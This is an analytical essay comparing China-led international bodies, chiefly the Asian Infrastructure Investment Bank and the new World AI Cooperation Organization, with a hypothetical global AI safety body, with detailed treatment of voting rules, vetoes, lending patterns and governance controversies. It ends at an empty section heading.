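# What China-led and other contested international institutions suggest for a global AI safety body

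## What are rival-sponsored institutions, and why compare them with an AI safety body?

China has founded or co-founded several international organisations since 2001, and Western governments have responded to them in very different ways. When the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) opened in Beijing in January 2016, Britain, Germany and France were among its 57 founding members. When 29 states signed the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, no major Western power was among them. Eight more states joined over the following weeks, and the 37 members listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* include no G7 or EU state. China proposed both bodies and wanted wide membership for both. The different responses probably come from some mix of what each body does, how it makes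 decisions, and how relations worsened in the ten years between the two launches.

A rival-sponsored institution is an international body that one power founds and mainly shapes and that a competing power views with suspicion. The sponsor is the state that proposed the body, and it usually hosts the headquarters and has the most influence on the design. The term covers American-sponsored bodies as well as Chinese ones, since a body that seems neutral and sensible in Washington can look like an instrument of American policy in Beijing or Moscow. Western participation means full membership, not observer status, by the United States, its treaty allies or EU states.

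An international organisation to deal with severe risks from AI would need a founder, and there are few plausible candidates. If either the United States or China proposes one, the other has to decide whether to trust the organisation. Governments have faced similar decisions about banks and security forums.

### Four bodies that China helped to found

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), based in Beijing, lends for infrastructure, mainly in Asia. It has $100 billion in capital and more than 100 approved members, making it the second-largest development bank by membership, according to Faude and Parizek (2020) in *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*. The United States and Japan did not join.

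The original BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) agreed in 2014 to found the New Development Bank (NDB), which opened in Shanghai a year later. It lends for infrastructure and sustainable development in emerging economies. Its membership has stayed far smaller than the AIIB's.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is a political and security body that China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in 2001. Its secretariat is in Beijing, and by 2024 it had ten members, including both India and Pakistan. Its leaders have since called for closer coordination of AI governance rules and technical standards, in a text that appears in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

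WAICO is the newest of the four. The agreement describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation for cooperation on AI and its global governance, with its seat in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It had 38 founding members by November, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), and China said its practical work would focus on developing countries.

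### Why dissatisfied states build new institutions

The two banks were created partly because of a dispute over voting power in the World Bank, which lends for development, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. In both, a country's votes depend mostly on its financial stake, which is supposed to reflect its weight in the world economy but often does not. Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, point out that Argentina holds more World Bank shares than Indonesia, whose economy is nearly three times as large.

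Reforms between 2008 and 2010 moved 4.59 percentage points of the World Bank's votes to developing and transition countries, bringing their share to 47.19 percent. This category oddly includes South Korea and Singapore. Later reviews produced only fractional changes. Vestergaard and Wade say this was partly because the United States resisted a meaningful rise for China, Japan did not want China to overtake it, and European governments held on to their individual seats on the board. The Bank's rules also make change difficult, because each member has a right to keep its existing proportion when the Bank raises new capital, so any shareholder can refuse to let others dilute its vote.

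In 2010, governments agreed to give emerging economies a larger share of IMF quotas, the sums that members pay in, but the US Congress held the reform up for five years. The amendment that allowed it to proceed took effect on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF, ten days after the AIIB opened. There has been little progress on relative shares since. The IMF's sixteenth quota review ended in what Business Standard's *A difficult choice* called an "equi-proportional" increase, which raises every quota by the same percentage and so leaves relative shares unchanged. Some countries had still not approved that increase in October 2026, when China's central bank governor pressed for a new quota formula and a timetable, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*.

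The IMF's current quota formula dates from 2008, and researchers at Boston University (2025) thought applying it had become politically unfeasible. In April, the IMF (2026) published guiding principles that commit members to work on a new formula but set no date. The principles also link representative governance directly to the Fund's credibility. In September, BRICS finance ministers were still asking for a stronger voice, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026).

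Morse and Keohane (2014) use the term *contested multilateralism* for what states do when they give up on this kind of bargaining and form a coalition that uses one international institution to challenge another. The term applies under three conditions: an institution with established rules already covers the issue; a dissatisfied coalition moves its activity to a different institution, old or new; and the rules there conflict with the established ones or significantly modify them. The coalition still wants cooperation among states, but on different terms, which it has usually failed to get from inside the established institution.

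A coalition unhappy with an international institution can challenge it in two ways. In *regime shifting*, the coalition moves to a forum that already exists. In the 1980s, rich countries wanted stricter patent rules from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where each country has one vote and developing countries wanted looser rules. So the rich countries took the subject into the world trade talks, where a country that refused the patent rules would lose the benefit of lower tariffs. In *competitive regime creation*, the coalition founds a new institution. Germany led a group of states that set up the International Renewable Energy Agency because, according to Faude and Parizek, the existing energy agency mostly served countries with strong fossil fuel and nuclear industries. China led neither effort, which suggests that the AIIB is a less unusual affront than some people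 make it out to be.

Challenges like these produce a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same issue, where none of them has authority over the rest. Development finance and AI governance both look like this today.

Morse and Keohane think that an older institution should normally give way once its critics have somewhere else to go, but they see two reasons why it may not. Its defenders may not believe the critics' threat, or members with a veto may believe it and still refuse to give way. Faude and Parizek focus on the first reason. They argue that a state shows it is serious by founding a bank rather than only complaining, because founding a bank costs money and risks an embarrassing failure. They add that if China had only wanted more infrastructure in Asia, it could have put more capital into the Asian Development Bank at much lower cost. This point seems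 weaker than the rest of their argument, because members of such banks cannot buy shares at will, and the United States and Japan, the largest shareholders, would have had a large say in whether China got more.

It is also unclear how much the signal achieved. The AIIB and the World Bank were soon financing projects together, and President Obama denied in 2015 that the United States had ever opposed other countries' joining. By Faude and Parizek's own account, though, the AIIB did most of the adapting. Vestergaard and Wade find very little change in the distribution of World Bank votes, which was the original grievance. The IMF reform did take effect days after the AIIB opened, but the timing alone doesn't show that the new bank influenced Congress.

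China's complaints went beyond votes. It wanted the World Bank to do more for infrastructure and growth, according to Brookings' *Lessons for the AIIB from the experience of the World Bank*, a commentary from April 2015. Chinese officials were also reading a report criticising the Bank's resident board, which cost $70 million a year and slowed projects. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2016), in *Varieties of contested multilateralism*, distinguish dissatisfaction with an institution's policies from dissatisfaction with its political order, and China had both. An institution can answer a complaint about policy by changing its programme, but answering one about its political order usually requires someone to give up power.

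Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that WAICO belongs in the same category as the AIIB. Writing shortly before the signing, they compared fifteen AI governance bodies and documents by whom they admit and what they emphasise. The Western-led ones mostly emphasise rights and safety, and several admit only states with shared values, whereas WAICO's proposed design combined membership for any state with a focus on development. The label still fits WAICO less well than it fits the AIIB. Morse and Keohane's definition presupposes an established institution with rules to contest, and AI had no equivalent of the World Bank, where other members could outvote China. Guey and colleagues themselves conclude that WAICO looks most like "a caucus with an address", a place where developing countries coordinate their positions.

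### What "credibility" can mean

People who argue about whether such a body is credible often mean different things by "credible". They may mean *independence*, where the body acts on its own judgement and not on its sponsor's instructions. They may mean *reliance*, where outsiders act on what the body says or promises, as when investors buy a bank's bonds or a government accepts an inspector's report. Or they may mean *capacity*, where the members can reach decisions and carry them out.

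A body can have one of these and lack another. A committee of the UN Security Council keeps a list of people linked to al-Qaida, and all UN members must freeze their assets. The Council added close to 100 names within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, so it had the capacity to decide. But people on the list could not contest their listing in any court, and European judges were unwilling to rely on the Council's judgment alone. In 2008, as Morse and Keohane recount, the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that put the sanctions into effect. WIPO had roughly the opposite problem in the 1980s. No single power controlled it, but its members could not agree on new patent rules.

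### Voting rules, with five members

Suppose five states found a bank with weighted voting, in which each state gets votes in proportion to the money it pays in. State A has 30 votes, B has 25, C has 20, D has 15 and E has 10. Who can block a decision depends on the voting rule in the founding treaty.

| Rule | What a proposal needs | Who can stop it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes, simple majority | More than 50 of 100 votes | Nobody |
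| Weighted votes, two-thirds | At least 67 votes | Nobody |
| Weighted votes, three-quarters | At least 75 votes | A |
| One vote per state, simple majority | 3 of 5 states | Nobody |
| Consensus | No formal objection | Any member |

A supermajority is any required majority larger than half. Without A, the other four states have 70 votes, which is enough for two-thirds but not for three-quarters. The higher threshold therefore gives A a veto, even though the word does not appear in the treaty. The blocking share is the smallest share that can stop a decision. Under a three-quarters rule, a state needs more than 25 percent, so B, with exactly 25 percent, cannot block a decision alone.

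If a sixth state joins with 20 new votes, A holds 30 votes out of 120, exactly a quarter, and loses its veto. A sponsor that wants both a large membership and a veto therefore has to check its share of the votes whenever a new member joins. The United States has such a veto at the IMF. Amendments to the IMF's founding treaty need 85 percent of the votes and the United States holds about 16 percent, so Congress could hold up a reform that most other members had accepted.

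With one vote per state, C, D and E could outvote A and B despite contributing only 45 percent of the money, which large contributors tend to dislike. Consensus protects individual members more, since a decision passes only if nobody formally objects, and E could block everyone else. The default outcome when members disagree therefore matters a great deal. Removing a name from the al-Qaida list at first required consensus, and three permanent members of the Security Council turned down Sweden's request to remove three Swedish citizens. In 2011 the Council reversed the default. If an independent ombudsperson recommends removal, the committee now needs consensus to keep the name on the list.

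Formal votes are rare. At the World Bank, the chair listens to the board and sums up whether it agrees. Yet everyone knows how many votes each speaker represents, and the officials whom Vestergaard and Wade interviewed said that this shapes the negotiations. It does not settle them, though, as Japan has the second-largest share of votes and its directors have often had less influence than that would suggest.

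### What an AI safety body might do

An AI safety body would be an international organisation that assesses AI systems posing severe risks, sets standards for them or verifies limits on them. Some of the less intrusive work has begun. A UN scientific panel of 40 members presented its first report in July 2026, though its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe also saw a need for independent evaluation of AI systems beyond what national safety institutes offer. A stronger body might test models before release, pass on warnings about dangerous incidents, or check that companies respect an agreed limit on training. A government can ignore a report it dislikes,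 but inspection requires it to show some of its most valuable technology to a body it does not control. The UN panel estimated that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. If either country stayed out, the body could still publish research and standards, but it would have no right to inspect what that country was building.

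## How did the AIIB attract Western members, and what did its voting rules give China?

Chinese President Xi Jinping proposed the AIIB in October 2013. By October 2014, China had persuaded 22 Asian countries to agree to a memorandum on founding it, according to *Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context* (Lichtenstein, 2018). Natalie Lichtenstein was the bank's first general counsel and had earlier been a World Bank lawyer. The memorandum, which no Western government had signed, already named Beijing as the headquarters and set the capital at $100 billion.

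American lobbying was part of the reason South Korea and Australia did not sign in 2014. US officials urged them and other countries to stay out of the AIIB. According to Oman Observer's *China's answer to World Bank faces its next test*, Washington warned that the bank would be a diplomatic tool of China and would fall short of the standards of American-led lenders. US officials applied most of this pressure in private.

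The United States had doubts about the Inter-American Development Bank in the 1950s and the Asian Development Bank (ADB) in the 1960s, partly because they might compete with the World Bank. Lichtenstein writes that it changed its mind both times when it needed to improve its standing in the region. It became a leading shareholder in both banks, but it remained cool towards the AIIB.

Britain applied to join the AIIB on 12 March 2015, the first G7 state to do so, and the Treasury presented the decision mainly as a commercial opportunity. An American official complained to the *Financial Times* about Britain's habit of accommodating China. Within a week, Germany, France and Italy announced that they would also apply, and South Korea and Australia did the same before the end of the month. The deadline for applying as a founding member was the end of March, which probably explains some of the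 rush, since a government that waited to see the final rules would have had no part in writing them.

Delegates from 57 countries attended the signing ceremony in Beijing in June 2015. Fifty countries signed then, and the seven that were not ready signed by the end of the year. Neither the United States nor Japan is among the 111 approved members listed in the bank's January fact sheet (AIIB, 2026).

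### What the negotiators agreed, and who wanted it

The chief negotiators finished in Singapore on 22 May 2015, ten weeks after Britain applied, so the Europeans joined a negotiation that was already well under way. The negotiators also approved a report recording shared understandings of how to interpret the treaty (AIIB, 2015). The report attributes these understandings to the "representatives" as a group, which makes it hard to trace a clause to a particular government.

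China kept the part-time, non-resident board it preferred. The AIIB's twelve directors live in their own countries and normally meet every quarter, whereas World Bank directors work full-time in Washington. Many commentators in 2015 saw this as a sign of weak oversight, but the European Investment Bank has had a non-resident board since 1957, and an official commission recommended one for the World Bank in 2009. John Maynard Keynes had also argued for part-time directors at the World Bank and the IMF, partly to save money, but lost to the Americans in 1946. According to Lichtenstein, the AIIB's treaty is the only one among comparable banks that requires directors to supervise management regularly and set up an oversight mechanism for the purpose. European negotiators may well have asked for this in exchange for accepting a part-time board, but that is a guess.

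The rule reserving capital for Asia is also hard to see as a Western achievement. The *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015), the treaty as published by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office, requires regional members to hold at least 75 percent of the capital unless a supermajority agrees otherwise. "Regional" covers Asia and Oceania, so it includes Australia and most of the Middle East. The ADB's equivalent minimum is 60 percent. Non-regional members, most of them European at the start, elect three of the AIIB's twelve directors.

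Lending standards are where the Europeans are most likely to have made a difference. Urgewald, a German campaign group critical of the bank, writes that most European governments saw membership as a chance to introduce their own ideas. The Articles require every operation to comply with the bank's policies on environmental and social impacts. They also require an open, merit-based process for choosing the president, which other development banks had promised but never put in their charters. The bank may not restrict procurement to particular countries under the Articles.

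However, a new bank's need to borrow from investors could also explain much of this. Lichtenstein points out that familiar rules made the AIIB easier for investors and rating agencies to assess. The drafters worked from the charters of older banks, particularly the ADB's. China would have had good reason to want a conventional bank even if no European government had applied.

In March 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese negotiators had offered to forgo a veto, which helped to win over the Europeans. By June the *Journal* was reporting that China would have one after all, according to Dawn's *China to have veto power in AIIB*. At the signing, China's finance ministry said that China was not deliberately seeking a veto and that its voting share would fall as other countries joined. Whether it could depends on the voting formula.

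### How the bank counts votes

Each member of the AIIB has votes of up to three kinds:

- *Share votes*: one for each share it holds. A share has a face value of $100,000, of which the member pays a fifth and promises the rest if the bank ever needs it.
- *Founding member votes*: 600 for each founding member.
- *Basic votes*: an equal portion for every member. Together, the basic votes always make up 12 percent of all votes.

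In the original allocation, for example, the treaty assigned 981,514 shares to the 57 founders and left the rest of the million unallocated. The founders' extra votes come to 57 × 600 = 34,200, so share and founder votes together total 1,015,714. Since basic votes must be 12 percent of all votes, these make up the other 88 percent, and the full total is 1,015,714 ÷ 0.88, or about 1,154,220. The remaining 138,506 are basic votes, about 2,430 for each member.

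| Member | Share votes | Founding member votes | Basic votes | Percent of votes | Percent of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 297,804 | 600 | 2,430 | 26.06 | 30.34 |
| India | 83,673 | 600 | 2,430 | 7.51 | 8.52 |
| Germany | 44,842 | 600 | 2,430 | 4.15 | 4.57 |
| Maldives | 72 | 600 | 2,430 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The formula moves some voting power from large members to small ones. The Maldives gets more than 30 times the voting weight that its capital alone would give it, and China loses about four percentage points. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, noted that China still has slightly more than 25 percent of the vote, enough to block decisions that require a three-quarters majority.

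China would have had no veto if basic votes had made up more than about 16 percent of the AIIB's total, rather than 12 percent. At the ADB they make up 20 percent, and the same share at the AIIB, with the rest of the formula unchanged, would have left China with 23.9 percent of the vote. This doesn't prove that China chose 12 percent to secure a veto, and 12 percent is generous by the standards of the World Bank, where basic votes are about 5.5 percent.

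Reports on the bank often confuse votes with capital. The Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)* gives regional members 75 percent of the voting power, but the 75 percent rule applies to capital. The most recent published figure for China's share of the votes is 26.54 percent, which The Week's *China's former Vice Finance Minister Zou Jiayi is AIIB's new President* (2025) took from the bank's data. Applying the voting formula to the shareholdings in AIIB's *Condensed Financial Statements (Unaudited) for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives about 26.1 percent. At least part of the difference arises because members lose the votes attached to shares they have not paid for on time, which raises every other member's percentage. Members owed the bank $204 million in overdue payments in June 2026.

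### What the veto covers

A supermajority at the AIIB requires two-thirds of the governors to vote in favour, and those governors must represent at least three-quarters of all votes. Each member appoints one governor. The directors, who run the bank's general operations, also need three-quarters of the votes for some decisions.

| Decision | What it needs | Can China block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
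| Approving a loan (directors) | A majority of votes cast | No |
| Admitting a member (governors) | A majority of governors with a majority of all votes | No |
| Adopting a major policy, or letting the president approve loans (directors) | Three-quarters of all votes | Yes |
| Electing or removing the president, raising capital, changing the board, amending the Articles (governors) | Two-thirds of governors with three-quarters of all votes | Yes |
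| Amending a member's right to leave or to buy its proportion of new shares (governors) | Unanimity | Yes, like every other member |

The supermajority also applies to suspending a member, lending outside the membership and closing the bank. China cannot block an individual loan on its own, and it could not have kept the United States out if most other members had wanted it in. Some early coverage overstated the veto. Global Trade Review's *AIIB launches with China behind the wheel* extended it to decisions on the bank's investments, and the Lowy Institute's *Four observations about AIIB's Articles of Agreement* included membership among the matters that need 75 percent.

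China also cannot make decisions alone. It has 26.54 percent of the votes, so it needs many other members for any majority, and even with India and Russia it would have only about 40 percent. To elect a president, it needs three-quarters of the votes and the support of 71 of the 106 full members' governors. Because of the second requirement, 36 small states could together block a candidate whom China and all the other large shareholders supported.

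China's veto over rules can still affect loans indirectly. The directors voted, by the required three-quarters majority, to let the president approve some projects, and China can block any candidate for president. Both presidents so far have been former Chinese vice finance ministers. The directors also use the three-quarters rule for fairly technical matters, such as revising the bank's financial and risk management policy in December 2025, according to AIIB's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). Citing China's voting power, the bank's own accountants class it as a shareholder with "significant influence" over financial and operating policies.

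### Could new members end the veto?

The bank has almost doubled its membership since 2015, but China's share of the votes has hardly changed. One reason is that most of the newcomers bought few shares. The 49 members that joined after the founders hold 32,424 shares between them, only slightly more than Britain holds alone. Another reason is that Brazil bought only 50 of the 31,810 shares that the treaty had set aside for it. The shares it left nearly offset all those the newcomers bought.

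New members normally receive shares from the unallocated part of the bank's original one million shares, as Canada and twelve other applicants did when the bank approved them (AIIB 2017). In June 2026, 23,678 of those shares were still unsubscribed. If new members took all of them, China would still have about 25.5 percent of the votes. To bring China down to 25 percent, other members would have to buy about 45,000 more shares ($4.5 billion of capital), roughly twice as many as remain.

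So the bank would have to issue new shares. Raising the capital takes a supermajority, which China can block. If China agrees to the increase, it has the same right as a World Bank member to keep its present proportion, and removing that right takes a unanimous vote. Hong Kong, a separate member that shares a director with China, provides a small extra margin with about 0.8 percent of the votes. The finance ministry was right that China's percentage could fall, but it can't fall below the veto threshold without China's consent.

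The 75 percent rule creates a similar obstacle for a large Western newcomer. Non-regional members now hold 23.7 percent of the capital, so they could buy only about 16,500 more shares, a little over half of Britain's holding, before reaching their 25 percent limit. The United States could join with a small stake, but a stake proportionate to its economy would need China's consent.

### How this compares with the American vetoes

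The United States has had the same kind of veto at the World Bank for decades. It held 35 percent of the votes in 1947, when amending the Bank's charter required 80 percent. When members agreed in the late 1980s to let the American share fall below 20 percent, which would have ended the veto, they also raised the threshold to 85 percent. The United States had 15.98 percent in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries*, so it keeps its veto by less than one percentage point. China had 5.75 percent, less than Japan.

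The United States would keep its veto at the IMF after the latest quota increase, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites work by the economist Dennis Leech, who found that the United States had much more power in the IMF than its share of the votes implied. Leech also found that the 85 percent threshold severely limited the Fund's ability to make decisions.

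China's formal veto at the AIIB covers more decisions than the American one at the World Bank. The United States cannot by itself block the choice of the World Bank's president, which takes a simple majority of the directors, or an increase in the number of directors, which takes 80 percent of the vote. By custom, however, every president of the Bank has been an American. Most development banks require 75 percent for major decisions, so China got its veto without an unusual threshold, simply by being much larger than any other member. A government that objects to the AIIB's rules because they let the sponsor block changes would have to make the same objection to the World Bank's.

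### Did members gain more influence than the countries that stayed out?

European governments argued in 2015 that they could shape the bank more from inside than from outside, and people now make a similar argument about WAICO. The United States replied that membership would lend respectability to a bank that China would control anyway. Both claims depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe, but we can partly check them against the voting rules.

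Joining gave Western members some formal power. The 24 members that belong to the EU or are Britain, Norway, Iceland or Switzerland have about 22 percent of the votes. With Australia and Canada they have about 26 percent, enough to block a president, a major policy or an amendment if they all vote together. They could use this veto to stop the bank from weakening its environmental and social policies, and non-members have no comparable power. But the group would lose its veto if either France or Germany voted the other way. For its membership, Britain has paid in $611 million and is liable for another $2.4 billion if the bank cannot meet its debts.

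Countries that joined the AIIB early gained more influence than those that joined late. Canada has more votes than Spain at the World Bank, but at the AIIB it holds 9,954 shares to Spain's 17,615 and has no founding member votes. Canada also had no say in the Articles, which were finished almost two years before the bank approved its application.

The evidence that Western members changed the Articles is much weaker. The headquarters and the size of the capital were settled before they joined the negotiations. China also got the part-time board it wanted and the veto it had reportedly offered to give up. The clauses that look most European are also the ones investors would have wanted. American criticism may have helped to produce them too, since a bank accused in advance of low standards had good reason to write high ones into its treaty. Non-members also share some of the benefits, because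 the ban on procurement restrictions lets American and Japanese companies bid for contracts the bank finances, although their governments have paid nothing.

The strongest evidence for joining is that Japan, which stayed out, could have denied China its initial veto by becoming a member. The negotiators divided the regional members' shares roughly according to the size of their economies, so another large Asian economy would have reduced the others' shares. If Japan had joined in 2015 with a stake equal to India's, and the other regional members' shares had shrunk in proportion, China would have started with about 23.4 percent of the votes and no veto. That stake is a cautious assumption, since Japan has more than twice India's votes at the World Bank. However, China might have insisted on a different formula if Japan had joined.

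Japan could probably have removed China's veto just by joining, but American membership would not have had the same effect. The United States would have drawn its shares from the quarter of the capital open to non-regional members, which would have reduced the European stakes and left China's almost unchanged. It could have strengthened the Western group only by taking votes from non-Western members such as Brazil and Egypt, or by persuading China to relax the 75 percent rule. The main reason for the United States to join was therefore what it could achieve by argument inside the bank.

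## Has the AIIB acted independently of Beijing?

It is hard to tell from the votes who controls the AIIB, because the directors have never turned down a loan. *Not Two Worlds* (Huikuri and Shim, 2026), a working paper on the bank's lending, reports that every approval has been unanimous. Staff and borrowers mostly decide a project's fate well before it reaches the board, so any steering by Beijing would probably happen at that stage, out of public view. That leaves indirect evidence, such as who gets the loans, how the bank responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and what a senior employee said after resigning in 2023.

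### Ten years of lending

The AIIB had financed roughly $70 billion in more than 300 projects by March 2026, according to *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System* (Zhu, 2026). It earned the top AAA credit rating within its first few years, and the World Bank trusts it enough to share risk with it. In 2023 the AIIB agreed to guarantee $1 billion of the World Bank's loans to governments, which freed the World Bank to lend more. The deal also spread the AIIB's risks more widely, according to Devex's *AIIB turns 10*.

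The AIIB has done much of its lending alongside older banks. Gutner's *AIIB*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the bank shared two-thirds of its projects with other lenders in 2018. By 2023 shared projects made up half of its financing, and Zhu writes that other development banks now lead and co-finance more than a third of its portfolio. The bank probably does more on its own than it used to, but these figures measure different things and don't show a clear trend.

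When the World Bank leads a joint project with the AIIB, the World Bank's rules usually apply, so it deserves part of the credit for the AIIB's good record. The two banks planned to finance a new state capital at Amaravati in India, with $300 million from the World Bank and $200 million from the AIIB. Landowners and farmers complained to the World Bank's inspection panel about "land grab" tactics (Kirk 2019, *China and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*). India later withdrew its request for World Bank financing, and the AIIB dropped out too.

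India is the AIIB's largest borrower. It has a long border dispute with China, which led to a deadly clash in 2020, and it has stayed out of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Danny Alexander, a former British cabinet minister who became a vice-president of the bank, cited the loans to India when people asked whether the AIIB was a Chinese bank. The loans show that Beijing has let the bank lend heavily to a rival. But India is the AIIB's second-largest shareholder and has been the World Bank's largest borrower over the years, so it would probably borrow heavily from any similar development bank.

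### Do China's friends get more loans?

Huikuri and Shim tested this with data on 326 projects from June 2016 to May 2025. They estimated the chance that each of 62 member countries, excluding China and high-income members, would receive at least one AIIB project in a given year. Their main predictor was the World Bank's lending to the country in the previous year. They also measured how closely the country voted with China and with the United States at the UN, its trade with each, the American aid it received, and whether it had joined the Belt and Road. Their controls included national income, growth and democracy.

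Countries that borrowed more from the World Bank were more likely to get an AIIB project the following year in every version of the main model, but the effect was small. For a country with an even chance of a project, doubling its World Bank borrowing would raise the chance to about 51 percent, going by the coefficient in the fullest model. Being a founding member of the AIIB would raise it to about 84 percent, and a seat on the World Bank's board would raise it to about 75 percent. Most board seats rotate within groups of countries by preset rules, so Huikuri and Shim treat gaining one as close to random.

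They also tried to establish that World Bank lending was a cause of AIIB projects. They used changes in the World Bank's cash reserves, assuming that these affect its regular clients differently from other countries and don't otherwise affect what the AIIB does. They report that an AIIB project is 11 percent more likely when World Bank lending is about 2.7 times as large (a one-unit rise in its logarithm). The size of this effect looks doubtful because it treats the model's coefficients as changes in probability. By that reading, a full move along the democracy scale would change the probability by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, since World Bank loans predicted AIIB projects up to three years later, while AIIB loans did not predict later World Bank loans.

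None of the measures of closeness to China predicted AIIB projects in the main models, but the study could have missed a moderate preference for Belt and Road countries. The estimate for Belt and Road membership is positive and would raise a country's chance of a project from 50 to about 63 percent, but the margin of error is too wide to distinguish it from zero. Huikuri and Shim also cite an earlier study of the bank's first three years, by Kaya, Kilby and Kay, which found that countries without close economic ties to China were more likely to receive AIIB money, the opposite of what favouritism would produce.

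Huikuri and Shim argue that China uses the bank to win over the World Bank's most important clients, since loans to existing friends would gain China less. They therefore don't conclude that the bank is independent. The board seats in Washington are their best evidence, because holding one doesn't make a country a safer borrower or increase its need for roads. They also found that the AIIB sends more project leaders with experience at Western institutions to countries that borrow heavily from the World Bank, although this test used only 97 observations.

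The pattern has other possible explanations. A government with a seat on the World Bank's board may get better at preparing loan proposals. The paper's tests all include projects that the two banks financed together, which would create some overlap whatever China wanted. Courting the other side's clients would also be fairly ordinary behaviour for a sponsor. Earlier researchers cited by Huikuri and Shim found that the United States had used World Bank and IMF lending to reward its partners, and that the World Bank temporarily cut its lending to the AIIB's founding members after the new bank opened. The loan data are good evidence against crude favouritism by the AIIB but can't rule out a subtler Chinese strategy.

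### The hold on Russia and Belarus

On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the AIIB (2022) announced that it had put all activities relating to Russia and Belarus on hold. Russia was a founding member and the third-largest shareholder, with about 6 percent of the votes. The Malaysian Insight's *China-backed bank halts lending to Russia, Belarus* (2022) noted that China had avoided criticising the invasion. The bank's management made the decision, and its statement referred to safeguarding the bank's "financial integrity".

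Russia was also due to host the bank's annual meeting in Moscow that year. Steven Kuhn, a senior official in Canada's finance department, told a House of Commons committee in December 2023 that Canada had built a coalition of members to prevent this. Kuhn said the hold on Russian activities also resulted from Canada's leadership and would continue indefinitely.

The AIIB's hold on new business in Russia is the clearest case of the bank acting against a friend of China, but that isn't quite the same as acting against China. There is no public sign that Beijing objected. Western sanctions had made Russian projects risky for any lender that depends on international investors, and China, as the largest shareholder, had its own reasons to protect the bank. Canada may well deserve credit for moving the meeting, but its claim to have caused the hold is harder to accept, because the New Development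 Bank, which had no Western members, also stopped new business in Russia that week.

### Bob Pickard's resignation and Canada's freeze

Bob Pickard, a Canadian, ran the AIIB's communications department from March 2022 until he resigned on 12 June 2023. Two days later he left China and tweeted that members of the Chinese Communist Party "dominated" the bank, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada halts activity at Asian development bank, looks to review its membership* (2023). China's foreign ministry denied the claim.

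That December, Pickard told the House of Commons committee that two party officials with offices next to that of the president, Jin Liqun, filtered the information Jin received and the issues he decided. He said his own assistant was secretly reporting his meetings with journalists and campaigners to one of Jin's staff, and that Jin's office helped write messages for Chinese media that differed from what the bank was telling foreigners in English. He also said the bank had ordered his department to publish condolences for Jiang Zemin, the former Chinese leader, though it had published nothing when Queen Elizabeth died.

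If this is accurate, the party had far more access to the president than the bank's treaty intends, since the treaty says the president and staff owe their duty entirely to the bank. But very little of Pickard's testimony was about loans. His examples of political decisions concerned travel, photographs and the condolences. He did suggest comparing the bank's borrowers with the countries in the Belt and Road, and expected a significant pattern. Huikuri and Shim have since made roughly that comparison and found no clear link.

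Chrystia Freeland, then Canada's finance minister, halted Canada's participation on the day the allegations appeared. Canada stopped attending board meetings, left its seat as an alternate director empty and withheld its fifth capital payment. Members that pay late lose votes, so withholding the payment has probably increased China's share of the votes slightly.

The AIIB (2023) quickly reviewed the allegations itself, having called them "baseless" in the statement that announced the review. The bank's general counsel led ten staff members in interviewing more than 30 people, under the supervision of a group of directors. The report, which the AIIB (2023) published on 7 July, says they found "no evidence of undue or improper influence" and blames Pickard for poor management and conflicts with colleagues.

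The reviewers had only 12 days, and they admitted that this limited whom they could ask. They also wrote that they could not verify Pickard's allegations because he had declined an interview and they never received the written submission he had offered. Some of their evidence was also weak. They cited statements from the bank's international advisers, whom the president appoints, and noted that board minutes and staff grievances contained no complaints about political influence. But the same report found that the grievance system had not responded adequately to staff and that the bank needed a better culture of speaking up. Employees who worry about the party's influence might not tell colleagues investigating for the bank.

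Canadian officials have not confirmed Pickard's account either. By December 2023 they had held more than 40 interviews and received about 30 emails from Pickard, but he could not support his testimony with documents. Kuhn still thought the bank's review did not fully address the seriousness of the allegations. Canada extended its inquiry to consult Australia, Germany, Sweden and Britain, which all remained active on the bank's board.

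Canada's participation in the AIIB was still on hold in October 2026, and its review was still open almost three and a half years after it began, according to China Money Network's *Canada Stalls on Rejoining China-Led Bank Amid Diplomatic Tensions* (2026). Relations between Canada and China have improved a lot since the review began. Their finance ministries signed a cooperation memorandum in Vancouver on 9 November (Canada's finance department, *Ministers Champagne and Sidhu deepen Canada-China economic ties and cooperation*, 2026), and Prime Minister Mark Carney met Xi in Shenzhen eight days later (Castillo, *Xi and Carney call for deeper ties as Canada looks beyond US*, 2026). Neither meeting seems to have produced a decision on the bank.

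Jeff Mahon, a former Canadian foreign ministry official, has suggested that China would see Canada's return as a win and that Canada should get something in exchange. If Canada returns as part of such a deal, its decision will be weak evidence of whether Pickard was right.

### Who oversees the president?

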